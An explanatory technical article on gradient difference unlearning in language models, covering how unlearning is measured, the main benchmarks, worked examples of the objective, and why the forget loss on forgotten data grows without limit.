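# Gradient difference unlearning and why the forget loss is truncated

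## What unlearning is and how its success is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data, or the knowledge a model gained from that data, from a trained machine learning model. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods for large language models, briefly continues training to raise the model's error on the material to forget and lower it on material to keep. Whether this works depends on the definition of success, and the common tests do not all measure the same thing.

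Requests to remove information from language models arise from privacy law, copyright disputes and safety concerns. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and language models can repeat names, addresses or medical records from their training text. Authors and newspapers have sued AI developers over copyrighted material. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing dangerous knowledge. Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot provide it even then. The researchers also caution that much scientific knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is as useful to defenders as to attackers, and deletion takes it from both.

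The sure remedy is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but for a large model this is too expensive to do on request. Requests can also require repeated rounds of removal. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the GDPR, which allows 30 days for deletion, so a request made 31 days after the first needs a separate round. Engineers can't simply find the relevant facts and remove them, because a model spreads its knowledge over billions of entangled parameters (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, 2026). *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines successful unlearning partly by its computation, which should be proportional to the amount of data to forget.

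The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence on the model the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* contains the examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. Formally it is the rest of the training data, but in practice developers use a sample. The *retrained reference* is a model trained without the forget set. It is the usual standard for successful forgetting because it shows how a model behaves without that data's influence.

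Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, base a definition of unlearning on that standard. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a distribution of models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same distribution as retraining on the retain set, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on either the parameters or the outputs, is at most some tolerance τ. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this and use "suppression" for methods that only lower the probability of certain outputs, including gradient-based methods, though "unlearning" is still commonly used more broadly.

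### From logits to loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token that could come next. Take the sentence "Mira Voss lives in Oslo", about an invented person, and pretend that only three tokens could fill the last place. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

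p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. The logits below are made up for the example.

| Last token | Logit | Probability | Logit after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 4 | 0.844 | 4.156 | 0.874 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.114 | 1.886 | 0.090 |
| Lima | 1 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.036 |

The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model puts on the correct token, here −ln 0.844, or 0.170. It would be 0 if the model put all its probability on Oslo, and it grows as the probability on Oslo shrinks. The loss on a longer answer is the average over its tokens. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on questions and answers, and averages the loss over the answer tokens only.

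The right half of the table shows one step of gradient descent. For each adjustable number, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that number rises. For a logit, it equals the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so it is −0.156 for Oslo, 0.114 for Rome and 0.042 for Lima. Descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size (1 in the table), so Oslo's logit goes up, the other two go down, and the loss falls from 0.170 to 0.135. *Gradient ascent* adds the gradient instead, which from the same starting point would lower Oslo's probability to 0.808 and raise the loss to 0.214.

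Training a real model takes far smaller steps and changes the logits only indirectly, through the parameters that produce them. The same parameters also produce the logits for every other sentence, so unlearning the sentence about Mira Voss changes the model's output on other sentences too, which is why unlearning needs a retain set.

### What a test can measure

Unlearning tests measure forgetting, kept ability, or resistance to relearning, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. To test forgetting, researchers ask the model about the forget set and measure how closely its replies match the true answers, often with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. They may also record the probability of the true answer, or run a membership inference attack, which uses the loss to guess whether a text was in the training data. To test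 kept ability, they apply similar measures to the retain set and add general exams such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. To test resistance to relearning, they train the unlearned model a little further, for instance on part of the forget set. If it recovers the old answers faster than the retrained reference learns them, it had probably kept some of that information.

The scores can be misleading. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 30 models trained on certain facts and 30 not trained on them, then checked how well each score separated the two groups. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random model from the first group above a random one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached only 0.79, since a reply can share most of its words with the true answer and still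 get the fact wrong. The truth ratio, a score from the TOFU benchmark that compares the probabilities of true and false answers, reached 0.95.

The choice of goal also matters a good deal for a method that works by raising the loss. A developer can try to match the retrained reference or to make the model as wrong as possible on the forget set. A model that had never been trained on the sentence about Mira Voss would still give Oslo some probability, because people live in Oslo. If that probability were 0.02, the loss would be 3.9, and a developer who wanted to match the reference should stop there, while one who wanted maximum error would keep raising the loss.

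Lee and colleagues report that, on questions about news articles, the model scored 63.9 before unlearning and the retrained reference scored 33.1, although the reference had never seen the articles. For the Harry Potter books, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. Gradient ascent alone brought the model's score to 0 in both cases, but the resulting models also scored 0 on the questions they were supposed to keep answering, so a lower score is not necessarily better.

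Overshooting has a cost for privacy as well. An abnormally high loss on a text marks it out just as a low one does, so an attacker can infer that somebody removed it. Lee and colleagues measure this by running a membership inference attack on the unlearned model and on the reference:

privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

A privacy leakage of zero is ideal, a negative value means too little unlearning, and a positive value means too much. On the news articles, gradient difference came within about two points of the reference on knowledge (31.0 against 33.1), but its privacy leakage was 108%. Since the reference's AUC was 0.47, the unlearned model's AUC was about 0.98, so the attacker could pick out the forgotten articles almost without error. The score on retained questions also halved, from 55.2 to 27.3.

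Dorna and colleagues found the same overshoot on TOFU. On their forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, gradient difference got 0.97 and the retrained reference got 0.31. On privacy, gradient difference got 0.003 and the reference got 1. Their procedure may have exaggerated the contrast somewhat, because they gave each method 27 tuning trials and chose the best settings on forgetting and utility alone, so nothing in the selection penalized excessive forgetting.

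The case for matching a reference model is weaker for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wants a model to be no help in making a pathogen has little reason to care whether a retrained model would help slightly more. But the lowest possible score is still an odd target on a multiple-choice test. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and a model that scored far below that would have to recognize the right answers to avoid them.

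### The benchmarks

*K-Bench* (2026) reports that three benchmarks from 2024 still dominate the field and criticizes each for evaluating the model through a single output channel.

**TOFU** contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, Maini and colleagues could make a reference with little compute, by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained model on all the authors and another on only the retained ones. TOFU's two main scores are forget quality and model utility.

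Forget quality is computed from the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one, after adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a high value means the test found no clear difference. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each on the retained authors, on real authors and on world facts. This mean drops close to zero if any one of the scores does. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient difference, and none gave a usable result. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, and with more authors, the models that did well on forget quality became unusable.

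Later work has found weaknesses in both the questions and the scores. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, nearly solved TOFU with a filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names and replaces the output with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retained answer intact. When they put a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, a model trained to say "I don't know" tended to refuse both. Gradient ascent's performance held steady, but from a lower starting level. *TULIP* (2026) cites an unlearned model with a model utility of 0.690, compared with 0.627 for the original, although unlearning had presumably not taught it anything. The probabilities averaged into model utility can rise while the written answers stay the same or get worse.

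**MUSE**, the source of the news and Harry Potter figures above, has six criteria: no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content, no privacy leakage, preserved utility, tolerance of large requests, and tolerance of repeated requests. It also has a retrained reference, but Yoon and colleagues object that its copying and knowledge scores treat lower as better without a proper comparison to that reference. Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that much of Harry Potter also appears on Wikipedia and social media, in documents that nobody has asked the model to forget. The privacy measure is also fragile. When Dorna and colleagues rounded model weights to 4 bits, which adds no knowledge, the kind of attack MUSE uses scored 0.48 out of 1 for stability.

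**WMDP** tests hazardous knowledge with four-option questions written by experts, as a proxy for the ability to help with an attack. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes the version in current use as having about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, with MMLU used to measure retained ability. WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge does not correspond to a known part of the training data.

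Thaker and colleagues showed that an unlearned model can keep its MMLU score yet do worse when the questions are slightly changed. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to forget. The original model generally did better after the swap, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles internal activations on dangerous text, fell by 28%. This is a fault of RMU rather than of gradient difference, but the standard test had not revealed it.

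**SUITE**, which Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) present in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, uses 25 real facts on each of four topics, including the Challenger disaster. Its questions test each fact directly, in reverse ("Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?") and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question elicits it. The retain questions fall into 16 tiers by closeness to the topic, from other facts about the same shuttle to distant subjects. Further questions resemble the forget questions only in wording or form, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep.

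Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with a narrower, older-style test, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the Challenger topic. On the older test, the model trained with gradient difference revealed none of the facts, and its score on retained questions rose from 27.7 to 44.9, but it had trained on those same questions. On unseen questions of similar closeness, its score fell from 36.0 to 13.6. On the nearest tier it fell from 44 to 0, and the model revealed 16% of the forgotten facts under some wording. RMU fared worse on forgetting. Its model revealed 4% of the facts under direct questions and all of them once the reverse questions were added.

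The training data caused part of the problem. When the researchers trained gradient difference on SUITE's own, more varied training questions, the share of facts the model still revealed fell to 4%. The average score over all retained questions was 45.2, compared with 51.1 for the original model and 23.8 after the narrower training. However, SUITE has no reference model retrained without the facts, because they come from the model's original pretraining. It can therefore show whether an answer still appears and how much else the model lost, but not whether the model matches one that never learned the facts.

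## The gradient difference objective

Gradient difference combines forgetting and retention in one quantity, which training then minimizes:

λ·L_r − L_f

Here L_r and L_f are the cross-entropy losses on the retain and forget sets, and the *retain weight* λ is a positive number that sets the balance between them. Because L_f is subtracted, increasing it lowers the objective. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the objective can decrease indefinitely.

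Write g_r and g_f for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters θ, and η for the step size. One step of descent on the objective is then

θ_new = θ − η(λ·g_r − g_f) = θ − ηλ·g_r + η·g_f

The term with g_r is ordinary training on the retained data, and the term with g_f is gradient ascent on the forgotten data. In practice a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of examples from the forget set and another from the retain set.
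2. Run the model on both batches and compute the average loss on each.
3. Multiply the retain loss by λ and subtract the forget loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the result and move the parameters a small step against it.

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues set λ to 1 and drew one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the computation proportional to the size of the forget set. They made five passes through the forget set, with a step size of 0.00001 and batches of 32. The largest task, with 20 authors and 400 questions, took about 60 updates. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients, so the actual updates follow the formula only loosely.

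Notation varies between papers. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) puts λ on the retain loss, as here. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses two step sizes and sets the forgetting step size to a fraction of the retaining step size. A fraction of one half has the same effect as λ = 2.

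### One step in numbers

Suppose λ = 1, η = 0.1, and the model has only two parameters. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the sum of each parameter's change times the matching entry of the gradient. The gradients below are invented.

| | Different directions | Nearly the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Retain gradient g_r | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Forget gradient g_f | (−1, 2) | (2.1, 0.9) |
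| g_r − g_f | (3, −1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Change in parameters | (−0.3, 0.1) | (0.01, −0.01) |
| Change in retain loss | −0.5 | +0.010 |
| Change in forget loss | +0.5 | +0.012 |

When the gradients point in different directions, the retain loss falls and the forget loss rises, as intended. When they are nearly the same, they almost cancel, so the forget loss rises about a fortieth as much and the retain loss also rises. Changing λ hardly helps, because both losses would fall by about 0.5 with λ = 2 and rise by about 0.5 with λ = 0.

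The gradients on forget and retain examples tend to be similar when the examples resemble each other. In TOFU, all the invented authors have similar biographies, and the questions about them are similar too. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10 of these authors, ROUGE scores dropped sharply on both the forgotten and the retained ones. Scores dropped less on real authors and barely changed on world facts.

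*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) gives a small example in which the gradients cancel exactly. A classifier has to separate positive from negative points on a line. There are five negative points at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The classifier is too simple to get all four groups right, so at best it misclassifies only the point at 3.

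The request is to forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining leaves two points there, so the best solution still misclassifies the point at 3 and gets the other 11 of the 12 retained points right. In gradient difference, with every point weighted equally, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at 4, so the training signal is the same as if there were nothing there. The best solution now gets the point at 3 right but misclassifies the two retained points at 4, leaving 10 of the 12 correct. Further training on the retain set may not repair this, because the classifier has settled in a local minimum, where every small change increases the retain loss.

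### Why ascent is not training in reverse

The usual case for gradient ascent is that training lowered the loss on the forget set by gradient descent, so ascent on the same examples should undo it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the rationale that ascent would approximately "revert" the earlier optimization and so approximate a model trained only on the retain set.

Gradient ascent does not exactly reverse even a single step of descent. In the Mira Voss example, one step of descent raised the logit for Oslo from 4 to 4.156. One step of ascent then lowers it only to 4.030, because the gradient at the new point is smaller (0.126 instead of 0.156). In real training, thousands of steps on other examples come in between, each using the gradient at the parameters of that moment. Ascent starts from the final parameters and has no record of the earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues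 conclude in their survey that ascent takes the model along a new path instead of back along the old one.

The objective also has a different goal from retraining. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write R for the summed loss on the retained examples and F for the summed loss on the forgotten ones, both divided by the total number of examples. Leaving aside a small penalty on large parameters, the three kinds of training minimize the following:

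- original training: R + F
- retraining without the forget set: R
- gradient difference: R − ρF, where ρ is a positive number

Deleting the data would change the weight on F from 1 to 0. Gradient difference changes it to −ρ, which is often far below 0. Because L_r and L_f are averages, ρ equals the number of retained examples divided by λ times the number of forgotten ones. With λ = 1, TOFU's 20-author task has 3,600 retained questions and 400 forgotten ones, so ρ is 9. In the 2-author task ρ is 99, so each forgotten question has 99 times the weight of a retained one, with the opposite sign.

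For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive exactly how far the result lies from the retrained model. With a single forgotten example, their formula reduces to

difference in prediction = e · s / (1 − s), with s = ρk/n

Here, e is the retrained model's error on that example, n is the number of training examples, and k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. Gradient difference makes the error 11% larger than the retrained model's if s is 0.1, twice as large if s is 0.5, and ten times as large if s is 0.9. The two models agree only if the retrained model predicts the example perfectly.

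For neural networks, the formula is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues found that training from the original model, where real unlearning starts, can end at a different solution that the formula does not predict. They also tried a version that takes less compute, using TOFU and a 1-billion-parameter language model. They used it to rank the retained examples by how much gradient difference and two related methods would disturb them. The rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.49, well above chance but no better than those of simpler measures such as each example's loss.

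Even so, ascent sometimes begins in the right direction. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model with 400 parameters on 100 random points, then tried to unlearn five of them. Combining descent on the retained points with ascent on the other five quickly brought the parameters closer to those of a model retrained without them, but the parameters then moved away again and never settled.

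Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe a case where even the first step moves the model away from the retrained one. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are to be forgotten. A feature occurs in 90 of the 900 retained examples and 5 of the 100 forgotten ones. In their simplified logistic regression, the model's weight on a feature grows with the share of the data that has it. That share is 9.5% in the original data and 10% in the retained data, so retraining would raise the weight slightly. Gradient difference with λ = 1 subtracts the forget average from the retain average, so the effective share is 10% − 5% = 5% and the weight falls. The original model is closer to the retrained model than anything the method produces, so stopping early cannot help. The proof covers only certain proportions and assumes that the features hardly overlap. The two results probably differ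 because random points in 400 dimensions have little in common, whereas the examples here share a feature.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also ran tests on small image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. They tried ascent alone and ascent alternating with descent. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. On one forget set, some of the alternating runs did bring the model's outputs on the forgotten images closer to those of the retrained models without wrecking its outputs on the other images. Those runs used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

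### The missing targets problem

Georgiev and colleagues trace much of this to what they call *missing targets*. The right loss for a forgotten example is the loss that the retrained reference would have on it. This value differs between examples, and gradient difference raises the loss without any information about it. They illustrate the problem with SCRUB, another unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while preserving performance on the rest. The model reached the right output for different images at different times, and it overshot on many before reaching the right output on others, so no single stopping point suited them all.

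The loss on some examples in the forget set should hardly rise. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually recognize it anyway, because it has seen many similar ones. But the loss on some retained examples should rise, if the model had relied on similar examples in the forget set to get them right.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the point precisely for a forget set chosen at random. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set, so it should do about equally well on both. The probability that its two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

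2·exp(−2·N·ε²)

where N is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. If the retrained model gets 90% of the test set right, it should get about 90% of the forget set right too, and an unlearned model that gets none of it right has missed the target badly.

Real unlearning requests are seldom random, and the objection is weaker for facts that nothing else in the training data implies. A retrained model would not know where Mira Voss lives. But the right forget loss is still a specific number, such as the 3.9 in the earlier example.

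Georgiev and colleagues propose supplying the targets as a remedy. They first trained classifiers to copy the outputs of a retrained model. This took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while a retraining run stopped early needed more than 60% to match the forget set equally well. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as real ones. However, making the predictions first required training thousands of models on random parts of the data. The researchers leave this computation out of the comparison because many requests can share it. A predictor that needed less computation gave worse results but still beat the earlier methods. All these tests used image classifiers with few classes, and the researchers expect that extending the method directly to language models would take a lot of computation.

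### Related methods

Three other methods use some of the same parts. In the table, KL_r is the average KL divergence from the original model's outputs on the retain set.

| Method | Quantity minimized |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | −L_f |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set alone | L_r |
| Gradient difference | λ·L_r − L_f |
| KL variant | λ·KL_r − L_f |

Gradient ascent alone is gradient difference with λ = 0, so the objective has no term that penalizes damage to the rest of the model. Maini and colleagues found that adding the retain loss gave better results on TOFU, although model utility first dropped sharply as forget quality improved, then slowly recovered as forget quality declined again. Ramakrishna and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the size of the retain set and may not extend to new examples.

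Method names can be misleading. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the method labelled as ascent on the forget set makes two passes of ascent and then fine-tunes normally on the retain set. The descent-ascent runs of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also alternate between ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set, although they show that for their logistic regression, alternating with very small steps is almost the same as doing both at once.

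Fine-tuning on the retain set alone relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to get worse on data they are no longer trained on. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* describes performance on the forget set declining over time, but Georgiev and colleagues argue that this effect is too weak in deep networks. Once a model fits the forget set, more training on other data hardly changes its predictions on that set.

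In a linear model, less than 0.01% of the change needed to reach the retrained model lay in directions that the retained points could influence. The rest came only from the penalty on large parameters, which slowly shrinks the parameter components that the data does not constrain. Fine-tuning alone therefore reached the retrained model quickly only when the penalty was strong.

**The KL variant** replaces the retain loss with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

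KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

Here P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i, and Q(i) is the probability that the model gives it during unlearning. The result is 0 if P and Q are equal for every token and positive otherwise. Maini and colleagues average it over the positions in the retained text.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. If unlearning changes these to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the cross-entropy loss stays at 0.357, because it depends only on the correct token's probability. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.069. The KL variant therefore preserves more of the model's behaviour, but it requires running the original model as well or storing its outputs.

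The divergence penalty also has two drawbacks that follow from its formula. First, the two models are identical at the start, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The first step is therefore the same as in ascent alone, and the penalty only takes effect after the model has drifted. Second, the original model learned from the forget set, so staying close to its outputs can preserve some of the influence that unlearning should remove. The penalty did not prevent collapse on TOFU. After two passes, one model's answer about an author's career ended with the word "running" repeated over and over.

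### Where the method came from

The name "gradient difference" seems to come from the January 2024 TOFU paper by Maini and colleagues, which credits the method to a 2022 paper by Liu and others. Ramakrishna and colleagues credit the same paper, as does *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which explains that the name refers to the difference between the two losses. *SIMU* (2025) credits both a 2022 paper by Liu and others and a 2024 paper by Yao and others.

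In *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) propose something other than gradient difference. They study a system that learns a series of tasks, some permanently and some only for a while. One of their examples is a household robot that helps with a medical treatment and must later show no sign of having done so.

CLPU-DER++ makes a separate copy of the network for each temporary task and trains only the copy. If the user wants the task forgotten, the system deletes the copy and the saved examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs. Forgetting is exact and needs no gradient ascent because the main network never learned the task, but each temporary task requires a whole extra network.

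None of the seven baselines in Liu and colleagues' experiments is an ascent method either. The closest are Experience Replay and DER++, which save a few examples from each task and continue to train on them. To forget a task, Liu and colleagues deleted its saved examples and trained the network to give every possible answer equal probability on that task, while continuing to train it on the others. This pairs a forgetting term with a retaining term, but it moves the outputs towards a fixed target, which gradient difference does not have. With ten possible answers, the loss at that target is only 2.3.

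Another baseline comes from *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021), which defines success as giving a wrong label to anything from a forgotten class. Their method, which also avoids ascent, ties each class to a random colour pattern during training and later stops rehearsing the patterns of the classes to forget.

The idea of combining descent and ascent predates the paper by Liu and colleagues. *SIGUA* (2020) describes a way to train on data with some wrong labels. In each batch, it uses ordinary descent on the examples that look good and ascent with a reduced step size on those that look bad. Its purpose is to stop a model from memorizing errors during training, but the update has the same form as gradient difference.

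Liu and colleagues warn against making a model as wrong as possible. Suppose a system has learned two related tasks and must forget one. A system that had learned only the other task would still do fairly well on the forgotten one. If the first system's answers on the forgotten task are random or worse, an observer can infer that it once learned the task and then had to forget it.

Their experiments support the warning. They trained one group of networks to learn a task and then forget it, and a second group that never learned it. They then compared the outputs of networks from the two groups, and counted how often the distance between them was within the range found among networks in the second group. With CLPU-DER++, 92% to 100% of comparisons were within that range on four image benchmarks. With Experience Replay, none were on any of the four. DER++ and the method of Shibata and colleagues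 scored 0% on three benchmarks, and 60% and 48% respectively on the fourth.

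## Why the loss on forgotten data has no upper limit

The cross-entropy loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Each time p falls by a factor of ten, the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, however small p already is.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
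| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1/128,000 (uniform guessing) | 11.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 46 |

The fourth row describes a model with no information, which would give every token the same probability. Some current models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, for which this gives a loss of about 11.8. A well-behaved model can exceed that loss on the occasional rare word. If it does so across a whole forget set, it is giving the correct answers less probability than uniform guessing would, which indicates confident avoidance rather than a lack of information.

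A model that never saw the forget set has a much lower loss on it. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report in *BLADE* that TOFU reference models retrained without the forget set still give its answers an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17. TOFU adjusts this probability for answer length, so it corresponds to a loss of about 2 per token.

The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. With three possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10, and so does a model that gives 1/3 to the correct token and 2/3 to one wrong token. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely wrong token. The margin is 0 for the first model and −0.69 for the second.

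### The push on the logits

The effect of ascent depends on the gradient as well as the loss. The earlier rule for the gradient of a logit follows from writing the loss as

−ln p(y) = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

where y is the correct token. The first term contributes −1 to the gradient for the correct token's logit and nothing for the others. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) for token i, which is simply that token's probability. The gradient is therefore

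p − e_y

where p is now the whole list of probabilities, and e_y is a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. For the correct token's logit, the gradient has size 1 minus that token's probability.

The push has this size in both descent and ascent, but it shrinks as descent raises the correct token's probability. Ascent lowers that probability, so the push grows towards 1 and stays there. A well-memorized token with a probability of 0.999 gets a push of 0.001, while a token already down to 0.01 gets 0.99. If a batch contains both, nearly all of the ascent acts on the token that the model has already stopped predicting.

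*CE-U* (Yang, 2025) describes these as gradients that vanish when the model is confident and explode when it is not. "Explode" is too strong for the gradient on the logits, because no entry of p − e_y can exceed 1 in size. The slope of −ln p with respect to p is −1/p, which grows in size without limit as p approaches 0. But the derivative of p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0, and the product of the two is only −(1 − p). Any exploding gradient must therefore come from the layers that produce the logits.

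AdamW rescales each parameter's step, so early updates are larger than a push of 0.001 suggests. But it rescales the sum of the examples' gradients, so it doesn't correct the imbalance within a batch.

### Ascent on three tokens

The next table continues the Mira Voss example, with the same starting logits and step size, and applies ascent directly to the logits.

| Steps | Oslo | Rome | Lima | Loss | Push on Oslo's logit |
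|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.17 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.257 | 0.070 | 0.40 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.554 | 0.094 | 1.04 | 0.648 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.770 | 0.083 | 1.92 | 0.853 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 5.19 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 9.12 | 0.9999 |

The first three steps add 0.23 to the loss, and the last two add 3.9. By then each step lowers Oslo's logit by almost 1 and raises Rome's by almost 1, so the loss rises by nearly 2 per step and reaches 29 after 20 steps.

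The model never becomes uncertain between the three cities. Uniform guessing would have a loss of 1.10, and the loss passes that value between the fifth and sixth steps, when Rome already has more than half of the probability. Lima gains a little probability at first and then loses it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", in which most of the probability that ascent removes from its target goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. The effect gets stronger as the target gets less likely.

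*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) found similar concentration in language models after unlearning the biology material in WMDP. Methods based on ascent sharply lowered the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. The models gave very high logits to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

The researchers also tested whether such models recognize when they don't know something, by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Several of the models chose it often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it was a sentence about the weather in California. When the positions of the options were shuffled, a model trained with gradient difference chose "I don't know" 19.7% of the time and the weather sentence 17.9%, where random guessing would give 20%. The original model distinguished between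 the two more, choosing "I don't know" 9.9% of the time and the weather sentence 3.7%.

### Growth with the number of steps

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute the collapse of models under ascent to this persistent gradient. They consider a classifier that computes each class's logit as the dot product of an example's features x and that class's parameters. When the probability p of the correct class is close to zero, the gradient of the loss for that class's parameters is −(1 − p)x, or about −x. Each ascent step, with step size η, then subtracts about ηx from those parameters and lowers the correct logit by about η‖x‖². This amount does not shrink, so after t further steps the logit has fallen by about ηt‖x‖², and the model diverges *linearly*, in proportion to the number of steps.

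The formal proof covers ascent alone, in logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that:

- there are no more forgotten examples than parameters, and no example's features are a combination of the others';
- the features and the starting parameters have limited size, and no example's features are close to zero;
- the features of different examples are nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of at most a constant divided by the number of forgotten examples, n.

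Under these conditions, the model's distance from the original after t steps lies between C₁·ηt/√n and C₂·ηt/√n, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the model's raw outputs on the forgotten examples.

The proof is by induction on the training steps. At the start, the push on every example has at least some fixed strength. Because the examples hardly overlap, the pushes on the others together change an example's output by at most half as much as its own push does. The output therefore moves in the intended direction, by between half and one and a half times the amount its own push would produce alone. This lowers the probability of the correct class, so the next push is at least as strong and the same argument applies to the next step.

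Descent on a single example also never fully minimizes the loss, because a probability of exactly 1 would need infinite logits. But its gradient shrinks, so the logits grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning, but they object to its speed. Their proposed replacement loss diverges logarithmically in the same setting.

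### Growth of the logits and weights

A result about a linear classifier may not hold for language models, which have many layers. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) studies networks of several feedforward layers, which are also a main component of language models. It first proves a lemma that if the loss goes to infinity under gradient ascent, the size of the logits does too.

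Let m be the largest gap between a wrong token's logit and the correct one's, and let C be the number of possible tokens. Then

m ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + C·e^m)

The right-hand side can become large only if m does, which requires at least one logit to move far from zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a loss of 46 requires a gap of about 34 to 46, so at least one of the two logits must be 17 or more away from zero.

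The theorem then traces the growth back to the final layer. This layer computes the logits as z = W·a, where a is the list of activations from the layer before and W is the matrix of output weights. The size of z is at most the size of W times the size of a, which leaves two cases:

- **The activations stay below some fixed size.** The weights W must then grow without limit, because nothing else can make the logits grow.
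- **The activations have no such limit.** The gradient for W has size ‖p − e_y‖·‖a‖. Under ascent the first factor does not fade, and it approaches √2 if one wrong token takes all the probability. The gradient therefore becomes arbitrarily large at some steps.

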